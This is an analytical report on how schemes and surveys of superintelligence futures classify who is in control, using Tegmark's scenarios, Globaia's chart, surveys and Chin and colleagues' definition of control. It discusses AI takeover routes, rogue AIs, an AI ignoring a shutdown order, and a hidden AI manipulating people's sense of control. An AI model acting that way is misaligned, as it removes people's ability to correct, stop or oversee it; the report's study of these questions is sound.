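# Human Control and AI Control in Schemes of Superintelligence Outcomes

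## What does it mean to sort futures by who is in control?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds expert humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many writers have tried to describe what the world might look like after someone builds it, and they usually sort the possibilities into types because they vary so much. Some of the types are pleasant and some are catastrophic, but most raise the question of whether people, machines, or no one would control what happens once machines outthink people.

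An outcome scheme is a list, table or chart that sorts futures with superintelligence into types, and its control dimension is the part that records who is in control. Some schemes state this dimension openly. In *Superintelligence survey*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) asked the public who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and 14,866 people had responded when the first results came out. More often, readers have to infer the dimension from the descriptions, as with Tegmark's twelve scenarios, which Conn (2017) summarises in a line or two each in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. The dimension can also concern who is able to refuse whom, as in a 2040 described by a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, where AIs can accept or reject human instructions while most people have no day-to-day choice about the AIs.

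### Superintelligence and alignment

Definitions of superintelligence differ more in wording than in substance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith requires an AI to be far better than any expert at basically any cognitive task where that is possible, a condition that excludes tic-tac-toe. Carlsmith argues that companies and states don't meet this standard, because pooling people makes them better than individuals at many tasks but not at nearly all of them. In an example he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, neither Microsoft nor the whole of Brazil could have played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000 much better than its single best player.

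The word "superintelligence" has also had a much looser official use in the United States since September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal departments to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still say "AI". An ordinary chatbot is a superintelligence in the official sense, but outcome schemes use the older, narrower sense.

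The narrow sense does not specify what a superintelligence would aim at or whom it would obey. Alignment is the usual word for the match between an AI's aims and what people intend or value. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, those people may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so calling an AI "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write that an AI that faithfully pursues what its developer intends may refuse a user's instruction, so alignment with the developer can reduce the user's control.

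The phrase "intend or value" is also imprecise. An AI that matches what people intend will do as they ask, while one that matches what they value may refuse because it cares how things turn out for them. Both count as "aligned", and this ambiguity causes much of the trouble with the control dimension.

### Control of a system and control of events

"Control" can refer to a system or to events. Control of a system is the ability to direct, correct or stop a particular AI system. Control of events is the ability to choose goals for society and reliably reach them, whether or not one directs any AI system. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar entry for each. It defines "control" as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it, and "collective autonomy" as a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared goals,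 with meaningful options for influencing its circumstances. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set and get goals. It criticises much of the literature for implying that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of events without making clear how.

People can direct every machine and still fail to get what they want. Chin and colleagues compare this to a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. They also mention courts struggling under a flood of AI-generated fake evidence. Suppose every litigant in a country has an AI assistant that does exactly what its user asks and stops on command. Some litigants ask for forged documents, and the forgeries arrive faster than judges can check them, until the courts can no longer establish what happened in anybody's case. Hardly anyone wanted this. Even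 most of the forgers probably didn't, since they would like the courts to work when they are telling the truth. Chin and colleagues therefore hold that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

People can also control events without controlling the AI system involved. Imagine a town that buys its electricity from across a border, where another country's AI balances the grid. The town cannot instruct that AI, inspect it or turn it off. But the town decided how much power it wanted, it has a contract, a second supplier and a month of stored energy, and its lights have stayed on for years. As far as electricity goes, it controls events. That control depends heavily on the second supplier and the storage. Without them, the town would have light only as long as the other country's AI kept providing it, and it would be much less clear that the town controlled anything.

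Public statements tend to mix the two senses of control. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for humans to "always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that this means AI doing what we want, with people able to tell when it is going wrong and step in, which is control of a system. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. That is a demand for control of events, and a country could fail to meet it even if every AI there had a working off switch.

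Control of events is also the harder of the two to define. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, want to strengthen human influence over the large systems that make up a society, but they doubt that making influence easier would be enough. They suggest that a direct democracy might not satisfy its citizens any better in the long term, and they find it unclear what it means for a large, complex system to serve individuals who are used to thinking on a smaller scale.

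### Humans, AI systems or no one

Outcome schemes usually put humans, AI systems or no one in control, and each category is broader than it looks. "Humans" covers both an accountable democracy and a dictator with obedient machines. "AI systems" covers machines that seized power and machines that people gave it to. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of the second case when he urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. "No one" covers futures determined by competition, accident or complexity rather than by the choice of people or machines.

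Carlsmith instead contrasts rogue AI power with everything else. He defines loss of control as a scenario in which rogue AIs, meaning AIs that seek power in ways neither their user nor their designer intended, become the dominant actors on the planet. Everything else includes power held by AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control, such as law-abiding AI citizens. A scheme with three categories would put those citizens in the same category as rogue AIs that take over. He adds that nobody in particular needs to have "the reins" after a loss of control, since many AIs with different aims could go on fighting and trading among themselves while humans no longer have any influence. Readers could correctly classify that future under either "AI systems" or "no one".

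Writers sort futures by who is in control, rather than by how rich or happy people are, mostly because they expect control to indicate other things about a future, most obviously its safety. If people can correct an AI, they can repair a flaw in its aims; otherwise, the flaw may determine what happens to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control scenarios as ones where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts it surveys believe such a scenario could end in human extinction, while others find outcomes of that kind implausible.

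The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". Its preamble lists losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control as concerns separate from extinction. On that view, a future where everybody is alive and well fed has still gone wrong if they no longer have a say in it.

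Arguably the best reason to ask who is in control is that the answer affects whether mistakes can be undone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose adherents hold that activating a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, meaning that people could never again reassert control over it or change its goals. If they are right, control is unlike wealth or health. Even a poor society can try something else as long as it still controls its own future.

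Each of these expectations can fail, though. Carlsmith thinks there are realistic scenarios where the future goes better, by human moral standards, if an AI goes rogue, because its values are better than those of the dictator who would otherwise have directed it. A dictator with obedient superintelligent machines might also be as hard to remove as any rogue AI. In that case, the dictator's subjects could infer very little about their safety, their freedom or their chances of a second try from the fact that humans are in control.

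### A prosperous city

An example shows how little the three answers specify. In an imagined city of two million people, an AI sets the budget, times the trains, assigns the hospital beds and drafts the laws. The citizens are prosperous, the streets are safe, and nearly everyone likes the AI. An elected council has the legal right to overrule its decisions or switch it off. In thirty years the council has never used this right, no citizen has asked it to, and nobody knows what would happen if it did.

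A reasonable reader could say that humans are in control, because the council holds the authority and the citizens want what they are getting. The council keeps its power even if it never uses it, just as a board of directors does when it has never overruled an excellent manager. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lends this reading some support. It argues that effective control does not require people to approve every action, since limits on what a system may do, automated monitoring and tested response procedures can reduce the work. Still, the humans in control need not be the citizens. The company that built the AI might be able to change the AI's aims overnight from an office abroad. In that case, nobody has lost control by the definition of Uuk and colleagues, whatever the citizens can or cannot do, because they define loss of control as the point where developers can no longer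 reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

Someone who looks at where the decisions come from will more likely answer that the AI is in control, because the council signs budgets it could not evaluate. The council may also have let every other way of running the hospitals lapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this predicament, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Humans can lose control this way without any AI seizing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "passive loss of control" for a similar situation, in which over-reliance on AI for decisions undermines human control.

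On this reading, the citizens' contentment also counts for little. People who grew up under the AI may like it because it shaped what they like. Getting what one wants is also weak evidence of control. People want the sun to rise and it does, but Chin and colleagues deny that humanity controls the sunrise, because it is certain to happen without anyone doing anything. The city's prosperity might be similar, at least from the citizens' position.

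"No one" also fits the description, though it takes a little more detail to show how. Suppose the council of thirty years ago, most of whose members are now dead, gave the AI its targets: rising incomes, little crime and clean air. The AI cannot revise the targets. The present council could, but it has never thought of a reason to and has half forgotten the procedure. Neighbouring cities have their own AIs, and whenever one city cuts business taxes, the others must follow or lose employers. Everyone is well off, but no one controls the city's direction, because the AI carries out a past council's aims and competition settles much of the rest.

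More facts would remove some of this disagreement, but two readers could agree on every fact about the city and still give different answers, because they mean different things by "control". Suppose the council tried the switch and learned that the AI would shut down at once, but that the city would then go without power and medicine for months. The council would have control of the system, but its control of events would look doubtful. Or suppose the AI would ignore the order to shut down, but would change its policies whenever the citizens came to want something different. The citizens would have no control of the system, but they would largely get to choose how things went for as long as the AI stayed willing.

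The city raises several questions. The most basic is what control is, and which abilities the council would need beyond a formal right and the AI's goodwill. Another is whether control comes in degrees, since the citizens might decide everything about parks and schools but nothing about the budget. A third is whose authority counts if the council, the citizens and the distant developer each give the AI a different order. The last is why the AI has behaved well. It may be willing to accept any instruction from the citizens, or it may care about them and have happened to agree with them so far. Nobody can tell which until the citizens want something that the AI thinks is bad for them.

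## How do published schemes and surveys record who is in control?

The imagined city took several paragraphs to describe, and three answers still fitted it. Published outcome schemes usually give each future only a sentence or two, so who seems to be in control depends heavily on the wording. Surveys give respondents even less detail, often a single question that doesn't define "control".

### Twelve scenarios in a sentence or two each

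In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes twelve scenarios for the next 10,000 years, which he chose to span a wide range rather than to cover every possibility. Before presenting them, he asks readers seven questions, including whether they want "humans or machines in control". He evidently treats control as a separate question, since he also asks whether they want superintelligence at all, whether humans should still exist and whether AIs should be conscious.

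Tegmark also remarks that to sort out the control issue we need to know both how well people can control an AI and how much an AI can control. The first is control of a system, while the second is closer to control of events, which Tegmark thinks physics limits. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back, which would feel like a four-month wait to a small, fast AI. An AI that ran the planet would therefore have good reason to leave local decisions to someone or something nearby. If it left them to people, they would make many decisions without controlling the world.

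Tegmark summarizes the scenarios in one table and lists their properties in another. Conn reprints the descriptions from the first table. The right-hand column below, added for this report, shows who the short descriptions suggest controls events.

| Scenario | What happens | Who controls events, going by the description |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | The superintelligences, though humans decide what happens on their own land |
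| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules that most people approve of | The AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and guarantee everyone an income | Humans, if cyborgs and uploads count |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can | Humans, except over superintelligence and the technical progress it would bring |
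| Protector god | A hidden AI maximises happiness while preserving people's feeling of control | The AI |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology and wealth it produces | The humans who hold it |
| Conquerors | An AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | The AI |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | The AIs |
| Zookeeper | An omnipotent AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | The AI |
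| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research | The humans who run the state |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological way of life | Humans |
| Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct before building superintelligence | No one |

Libertarian utopia is the hardest row to fill in, because humans control some zones but only as long as superintelligent AIs neither take the land nor persuade them to sell it. The AIs own most of the zones where machines live, and Tegmark writes that no one else can challenge their power. They have agreed on a system whose only rule is the protection of private property, including property owned by humans. Early on, groups of humans formed zones where they make the rules, and they ban machines of human-level intelligence and the sale of property to non-humans. But Tegmark asks why machines that need nothing from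 people would go on respecting human property. He adds that the machines could persuade people to sell land, since even a committed opponent of technology might do so to save a sick child.

It is also unclear who counts as human. An upload is a human mind transferred into software. Tegmark regards uploads as the extreme end of a spectrum of cyborgs, people who have merged with machines to some extent, and he lists cyborgs as a third group that might be in control, alongside humans and machines. If a council of uploads governed a city, readers could reasonably write either "humans" or "machines" in the column.

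### Comparing the scenarios in pairs

In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario the superintelligence runs society, whereas in his enslaved god scenario humans confine it. The enslaved god's technology and wealth can serve good or bad ends depending on its human controllers, and Tegmark does not specify in his summary how many controllers there are.

He describes life under the benevolent dictator in much more detail. Everybody has a bracelet or implant through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or execute them. The AI has also divided the Earth into sectors for purposes such as learning, art, religion and wildlife, and people can at first move freely between them. Sectors can have their own rules, and most people who break one can choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. People who break the universal rules, which include a ban on trying to create a rival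 superintelligence, don't get this choice.

Suppose a tyrant controls an enslaved god. His ordinary subjects cannot vote him out, and ordinary residents of the knowledge sector in the AI-ruled world cannot vote out the AI, but the residents have more choice about how to live and probably have better lives. A column on human control would still have "yes" for the tyrant's world and "no" for the AI's. Both entries are accurate, because one human controls events in the tyrant's world and no human does in the AI's. They would mislead only readers who took "humans" to mean most people, though that is a natural reading.

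If control means power over events, the AI is in control in both the protector god and zookeeper scenarios, because it is omnipotent in each. The scenarios differ mainly in how the AI treats people and how they feel. The protector god hides so well that many people doubt it exists, while the zookeeper's humans know exactly what has happened to them.

A protector god intervenes only in certain ways, so people's own choices might still settle a good deal. Whether they do depends on how the AI responds when people choose something that will make them unhappy. If it lets them go ahead, they have some control, though the AI can take it back. If it quietly changes the result, they only feel in control, and that feeling isn't evidence of control because the AI preserves it either way. The zookeeper's humans are also not the only ones living in a zoo, since Tegmark calls the benevolent dictator's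 Earth a "highly enriched zoo environment" that is fun to live in.

Nobody has built a superintelligence in the 1984 or egalitarian utopia scenarios. The surveillance state prevents it in 1984. In egalitarian utopia, people have no incentive to build one, according to a summary of the book on the website Innovation Vista. Both scenarios get a "yes" for human control, although 1984 is a police state and egalitarian utopia is a society with a guaranteed income. That answer is correct but barely helps a reader choose between them. Someone who prefers egalitarian utopia presumably cares about how humans share power and wealth, which a record of whether humans have control leaves out.

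Innovation Vista also groups the scenarios in which humans and superintelligence coexist by the AI's reason for coexisting, rather than by who is in control. The enslaved god coexists with people because they force it to. In the libertarian utopia, protector god, benevolent dictator and zookeeper scenarios, the AI is friendly and wants to coexist. This grouping separates an AI that is compelled from one that chooses, which a control column does not do. But an AI may want people around without caring much whether they are happy, so the grouping also puts the zookeeper among the friendly AIs, although the people in its zoo are miserable.

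### Leaving control out, or splitting it

Some writers sort futures without using control. The headings of *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list, mostly concern whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do) exists and whether people survive. One heading covers futures with AGI "in which we die", and another covers futures in which people survive and things are fairly normal. Enslaved god and benevolent dictator would both go under survival. This loses the difference in who is in control, but readers are much more likely to agree on whether people are alive than on whether they are in control.

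In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) assumes superintelligences far more powerful than people and asks how they would judge humanity if they were sentient. He proposes eight moral principles that such AIs might hold. He has high confidence that they might treat weaker beings well in the hope that their own successors will do the same for them, and that they would put their own needs above those of humans. He has low confidence that they would feel any special obligation to humanity for having made them. He says these ratings are subjective and have no empirical support. Still, it makes sense to start from this assumption if one expects AIs to control events in every future worth considering. A scheme would then record the same answer for who is in control in every future, and the futures would differ mainly in what the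 AIs thought of people.

A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future builds scenarios for 2040 around two questions about control instead of one. The first is whether citizens can see what AI does in their daily lives and make choices about it, including saying no. The second is whether an AI can recognise that an instruction would lead it to break the law or violate human rights, and refuse it. The contributor adds that an AI could do this without being an AGI.

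The two questions have four combinations of answers, and in one of them both sides can refuse. For example, a health ministry might order its AI to give patients' records to the police, and the AI might refuse because it recognises that the order is illegal. The patients are also free to see a human doctor instead of the AI. The ministry has less control than it would over an obedient machine, while the patients arguably have more than they would otherwise. Neither "humans" nor "AI" accurately describes who is in control here, because the AI's refusal took power from some people and protected it for others.

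### Control as a position on a chart

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive page of charts, plots 34 futures by how much control humans retain (horizontal axis) and how well humans fare (vertical axis). Twenty-six are ways for humans and AI to coexist, from "egalitarian utopia" to "cosmic coalition". The other eight are routes to an AI takeover, which the viewer can overlay on the chart.

The chart has an advantage over a list of descriptions because it plots human control and wellbeing separately, so readers can quickly see which futures would have one without the other. A scenario like the protector god could go at the top left, with little human control and a great deal of wellbeing, and one like 1984 could go towards the bottom right, with more human control and little wellbeing.

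Globaia concludes from the clustering of the dots that "most scenarios involve surrendering control". This describes the list of scenarios and is not a forecast. The number of dots in each part of the chart depends on which futures the makers included and how finely they divided them. If the eight takeover routes all count as surrendering control, only ten of the 26 forms of coexistence must also involve it to make a majority, 18 of 34. Someone could reverse the finding, with no new evidence about AI, by dividing "humans keep control" into twenty kinds of democracy.

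*60+ Possible Futures* illustrates the same problem. Its author offers to add any future that does not overlap much with the others and that the author gives at least a 0.01% chance of happening. A future that barely qualifies gets one entry, the same as a future a thousand times more likely.

Globaia gives no rule for placing the futures comparable to the one for its separate chart of expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which includes only figures that it could trace to the person's own words. The positions are presumably the makers' own judgements, which may be unavoidable with imagined worlds, but each dot combines several judgements that a viewer can't see. Placing 1984 requires deciding whether control by a small elite counts for as much as control by everybody, and placing the protector god requires deciding whether the feeling of control counts for anything. The axis shows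 how much control humans retain, so calling a future a "surrender" also requires a cut-off somewhere along it.

The same caution applies to any pattern that connects the two axes. If the dots rose towards the right, the people who placed them may simply have expected control to be good for wellbeing. Two people could place the dots separately as a modest check. If they disagreed much more about the horizontal positions than the vertical ones, they probably meant different things by "control".

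Globaia adds that "the downside scenarios are the ones that cannot be reversed". The chart has no axis for reversibility, and the bad futures are probably not the only permanent ones. People would presumably find a protector god as hard to remove as a zookeeper, though they would have less reason to try.

### Control as an assumption

Control can also be a premise of a scheme. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts experts' beliefs about AI rather than possible futures, and an assumption about control separates two of its three groups.

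Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They reason that once AI can do most AI research, even a small lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up. In their view, the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that can neutralise its rivals with little harm to itself. It can then forcibly stop all other AI programmes and make its position permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out that this assumes the operators will be technically able to keep the superintelligence under their control.

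The extinction doctrine's adherents mostly accept this picture of how fast and how far AI will develop, but they reject the assumption about control. They think people are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before building it, and that humanity will therefore probably lose control. This could happen suddenly, if an AI that had seemed cooperative takes over, or gradually, if people cede control as AI systems replace them in one role after another. The result would be extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their power over the course of civilisation.

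The two camps disagree about whether operators can control the system they have built. They disagree much less about whether most people will control events. If the dominance doctrine is right, only one state or company will. Some proponents hope that a coalition of democracies would win and then use its position to press other countries to agree not to develop such AI, which would be gentler than disarming them by force. The paper also notes that the winning state may be unable to remain stable internally. A citizen of a losing country could still expect little say under either doctrine, though she is more likely to be alive under the dominance doctrine.

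Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to automate a large share of human tasks without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. They do not think it will let one actor prevail over all the others, and they expect people to keep taking part in the economy, even if only as consumers and owners of capital. The main risks they see include extreme concentration of power and mass manipulation. For them, the question is mostly which humans will be in control. The answer may not reassure people who take part only as consumers, because those who do no work and own little have few ways to influence a government or a company.

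The three doctrines correspond only loosely to "some humans", "AI systems" and "much the same people as now", because the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp and many experts hedge between them. An expert who thinks there is an even chance that people can control superintelligence, for example, is halfway between dominance and extinction. Recording only the doctrine such experts lean towards leaves out the probability they assign to human control.

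### What surveys ask about control

Some surveys ask people what they want and others ask what they expect, and readers can easily miss the difference when the results are quoted together. Tegmark's reader survey asked what people wanted: who should be in control. Anyone who came across it could take part, so the respondents were people interested enough to answer, not a sample of any country's public. An earlier question asked whether they wanted superintelligence at all and mentioned the worry that superintelligent machines would end up controlling us, which may have made some respondents warier of AI control when they were later asked about it.

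The survey also invited people to choose among the twelve scenarios, so a respondent could answer that humans should be in control and then pick protector god as the best future. Someone might reasonably do this because control may seem essential in the abstract but less so in a full description of a happy world. Tegmark seems to have anticipated such shifts, because in *Life 3.0* he recommends writing down answers to the seven questions before reading about the scenarios and revisiting them afterwards. For a question this abstract, the change between the two answers may be more informative than either answer alone.

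*The Future of Human Agency*, published in 2023 by Elon University and the Pew Research Center, reports the views of 540 technology innovators, researchers, policy leaders and activists. Of these, 56% expected that by 2035 smart machines would not let humans easily be in control of key decisions, and 44% expected that they would. Elon University describes the canvass as nonscientific, so the percentages apply only to the respondents and not to experts in general. The respondents answered in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

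The wording of the question makes the result hard to interpret. Elon University asked whether the designers of AI-powered systems would let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" that matters to their lives. Because of the word "easily", an expert who expected control to take a lot of effort should have answered no. The word "most" is also a problem, because a person can control most of her decisions but not the key ones. For example, she might make a hundred decisions a week with the help of software and control 95 of them, including her playlists, routes and shopping, but not the five about her mortgage and medical treatment. Elon University's summary of the results refers to "key" and "essential" decisions, although the question asked about most decisions.

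One of the main reasons the 56% gave was that powerful interests, both capitalist and authoritarian, have little incentive to let individuals control their tools, so the figure also doesn't measure how many respondents expected AI to be in control. Russ White, for example, predicted that humans could end up "under the control of a much smaller group of humans". The forecaster Paul Saffo expected those who manage the machines to grant people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity". This resembles the protector god scenario, with human managers in the AI's place. A scheme with the categories humans, AI systems and no one would have to put both predictions under humans.

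The 44% also varied in their views. Some expected companies to protect people's agency because customers would demand it. Others expected human agency to grow in some cases and shrink in others, depending on who owned a system and what it was for, and believed that only some of the technology would make control easy. The split might have looked quite different if there had been a third option, "in some areas but not in others".

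Not everyone canvassed thought a loss of control would be bad. Marcus Foth argued that, given the problems humanity faces, it would be good if "the humans who are in control now" no longer were by 2035. His view was consistent with either answer, since the question was about what would happen and his objection was to the people currently in charge.

### Safe and controllable

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, polled 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

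The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI on certain conditions with people who would not accept it at all. For expert-level AI, the institute reports the two groups separately, with 17% saying never and 40% wanting a halt until it is proven controllable and safe. If a similar share said never to superhuman AI, fewer than half of those polled were asking for proof of safety and control. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* omits this distinction and gives the same 64% as the share who think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Someone reading only that version could easily conclude that 64% of Americans would welcome superintelligence once scientists had approved it.

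"Safe and controllable" also combines two properties, and an AI could have either without the other. Tegmark's protector god is safe, at least in the sense that people come to no harm, but nobody can control it. A cruel government could control an enslaved god and use it to harm anyone the government dislikes. Respondents who insist on both properties, who care only about safety and see control as the way to get it, or who value control for its own sake would all choose the same answer, so the poll cannot measure how much the public values human control.

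In a second result from the poll, again 64% of respondents wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven to be safe, and the institute does not mention control in its account of that result. The matching figures do not show that adding "controllable" makes no difference to people, because the questions differ in other ways. One concerns an immediate pause and the other the conditions for future development, and "advanced AI" is broader than "superhuman AI". A pollster could test the effect more cleanly by asking a random half of the sample about AI that is proven safe and the other half about AI that is proven safe and controllable, with no other changes. The pollster could also ask directly whether people would accept a superintelligence that was certain to treat them well but that no one could overrule.

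Perhaps no superintelligence could be both safe and controllable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that humans are not safe even to themselves, and that people in control of a superintelligence could give it contradictory or malevolent orders. If the AI makes the decisions instead, because it knows better what will keep people happy and safe, then people are no longer in control. The paper concludes that either people or an AI may be in control, but that neither option provides both control and safety. If that is right, people who answered that we should wait "until" superintelligence is safe and controllable have in effect answered "never".

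The argument shows convincingly that control does not guarantee safety. It is less convincing as a proof that the two can never go together, because it sets a very strict standard for safety. People call aeroplanes safe and controllable even though a pilot could deliberately crash one, because training, checks and a second pilot keep crashes rare. A superintelligence that carried out drastic orders only with the consent of several independent bodies might be safe and controllable in the same sense. But one disaster with a superintelligence could be far worse than a plane crash, so keeping disasters rare might not be enough.

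Andy Burnham's demand that humans always retain control over AI systems differs from the poll's, because a superintelligence could not meet it just by being safe. It would rule out a protector god, however well that god treated people, but allow an enslaved god even if a tyrant controlled it. Only his further demand that elected governments shape AI's future would exclude the tyrant. The Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute most wanted international scientific organisations to determine the course of advanced AI, with national governments a very close second.

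The two demands also differ in how long they last. The poll's condition applies before development, and the poll records no further objection from respondents who answered "until" once the proof exists. Burnham said "always", so his demand continues after development. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe and controllable, and ten years later people found they could no longer correct it, its developers would have met the poll's condition but not Burnham's.

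## What must people be able to do to be in control?

Chin and colleagues define control in unusual detail. Their short definition is the ability to set and get goals. Their full definition also requires that the goals be plausibly attainable and "not a foregone conclusion", and that whoever sets them achieve them reliably. A goal can be any state of the world, or range of states, that someone desires.

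These conditions also mean that nobody controls whether they win a fair lottery, because a win would be luck. What counts as plausible changes over time. Landing on the moon was an idle wish for most of history but a reasonable goal by the mid-twentieth century.

Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it. They count people, companies, states and loose communities such as the world's mathematicians as entities, and they allow that a sufficiently goal-directed AI could be one too. A system is whatever the entity uses, including people with goals of their own. A delivery company, for example, reliably gets parcels to doors by setting routes, wages and bonuses, without steering the trucks itself. Similarly, people could control events while an AI made nearly all the decisions, as long as the AI worked as their system.

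They also express this as a function. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. People are in control of a particular goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for some system *s* available to them. They are in control in general if they only ever set goals and use systems for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes".

Oddly, people can meet the general version by wanting very little. For example, prisoners who want only a walk in the yard, and whose guards allow it whenever they ask, achieve every goal they set. Chin and colleagues say that giving up at the first failed goal is a loss of control, but these prisoners may have grown up in the prison and never failed at anything. The version about particular goals is safer for comparing futures, because a reader can pick a goal, such as leaving the prison, and ask whether the prisoners have any way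 to achieve it, even if none of them wants to leave.

### A food supply run by AI

Suppose an AI runs the food supply of a country of ten million people, from choosing the seeds to driving the delivery vans, and nobody has gone hungry for years. According to Chin and colleagues, the people need four things to be in control of their food, and being well fed doesn't prove that they have all four.

People must be able to set goals and change them. Suppose that long ago, during a food shortage, parliament told the AI to get as many calories as possible from every field. Now people want more fruit and some of the woods back. They meet this requirement if parliament can give the AI new instructions and the AI follows them. They fail it if parliament is deadlocked, if the AI cost so much that nobody will pay to replace it, or if it runs somewhere out of reach and nobody can turn it off.

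Control is harder to judge when people set the goals but the AI has shaped what they want. For example, an AI that has planned everyone's meals for a generation might have taught people to love whatever is cheapest to grow. Chin and colleagues cite a field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on the algorithmic feed shifted users' political attitudes, and that the shift persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. Chin and colleagues judge such cases by whether a person's new goals still serve their higher ones. By this test, if the new tastes make people ill and they still want to be healthy, they have lost some control. The test gives no clear answer if the AI has also changed their idea of health, because the new tastes then don't conflict with anything they want.

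The second requirement is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The AI measures soil and stocks, decides what to plant and where to send food, and acts on those decisions. It can go wrong at any of these steps. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app and so overlooks elderly passengers who don't use the app. An AI that measured hunger only through online orders would likewise overlook elderly people who don't order online. It might also detect a shortage but send the flour a week late.

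People can have a part in the loop even though the AI carries out every step, because a loop can also operate on another system. They can monitor the AI, decide whether it is doing what they want and step in if it isn't. They don't need to know how wet any particular field is, but they do need some way to find out who is hungry without relying on the AI's reports, and some action that changes what the AI does. Their loop also has to be fast enough. If one bad decision can empty the shops in a week, a yearly review by parliament is too slow to keep people in control.

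The people and their systems also need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the food supply. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, called this requisite variety. A single blight can starve a country that depends on a single crop. Reserves help, but Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A full granary doesn't help in a famine if a minister has to sign for its opening and the minister has fled.

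Similar systems tend to fail together, which also reduces capacity. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate by Tully and colleagues that three companies supplied 88% of the business market for language model access in 2025. If every country's food AI came from the same few companies, the systems might all misjudge the same drought, leaving no country with a surplus to send to the others.

To be in control, people also need skills of their own in case the AI stops. In a trial by Liu and colleagues, people who had worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems after losing it without warning, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. People who hadn't farmed for a generation would presumably be in a worse position if they lost the AI that farmed for them. But Chin and colleagues don't think people must keep every old skill. Few people can light a fire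 by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made them better at lighting fires, which is a worthwhile trade as long as they can still get matches.

The last requirement is alignment, meaning that the goals of the system's parts fit together well enough. The term here applies to the parts of any system, human or machine, not only to an AI and the people it serves. Suppose the food AI is several AIs. One raises yields by planting varieties that ripen late, while another saves money by closing the cold stores in autumn. Both meet their targets, but the harvest rots because the cold stores are closed when it comes in. Goals can also conflict over time, as when a farmer in a famine eats the grain he needs for next year's planting.

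Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment usually reduces capacity. If a delivery van may never leave its assigned route, it can't take the food elsewhere, but it also can't drive around a flood. People who insist on approving every departure from the plan may therefore have less control over whether they eat.

The four requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the loss of the space shuttle Challenger both as a lack of capacity, because a rubber seal couldn't withstand the cold, and as a conflict between launching often and launching safely. A hungry village might mean that the AI has poor information or that it doesn't care about villages. The difference may not matter to someone who is only classifying the future, but it matters to the villagers, because better information won't help if the AI already knows they are hungry.

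### Indirect control, fragile control and control over others

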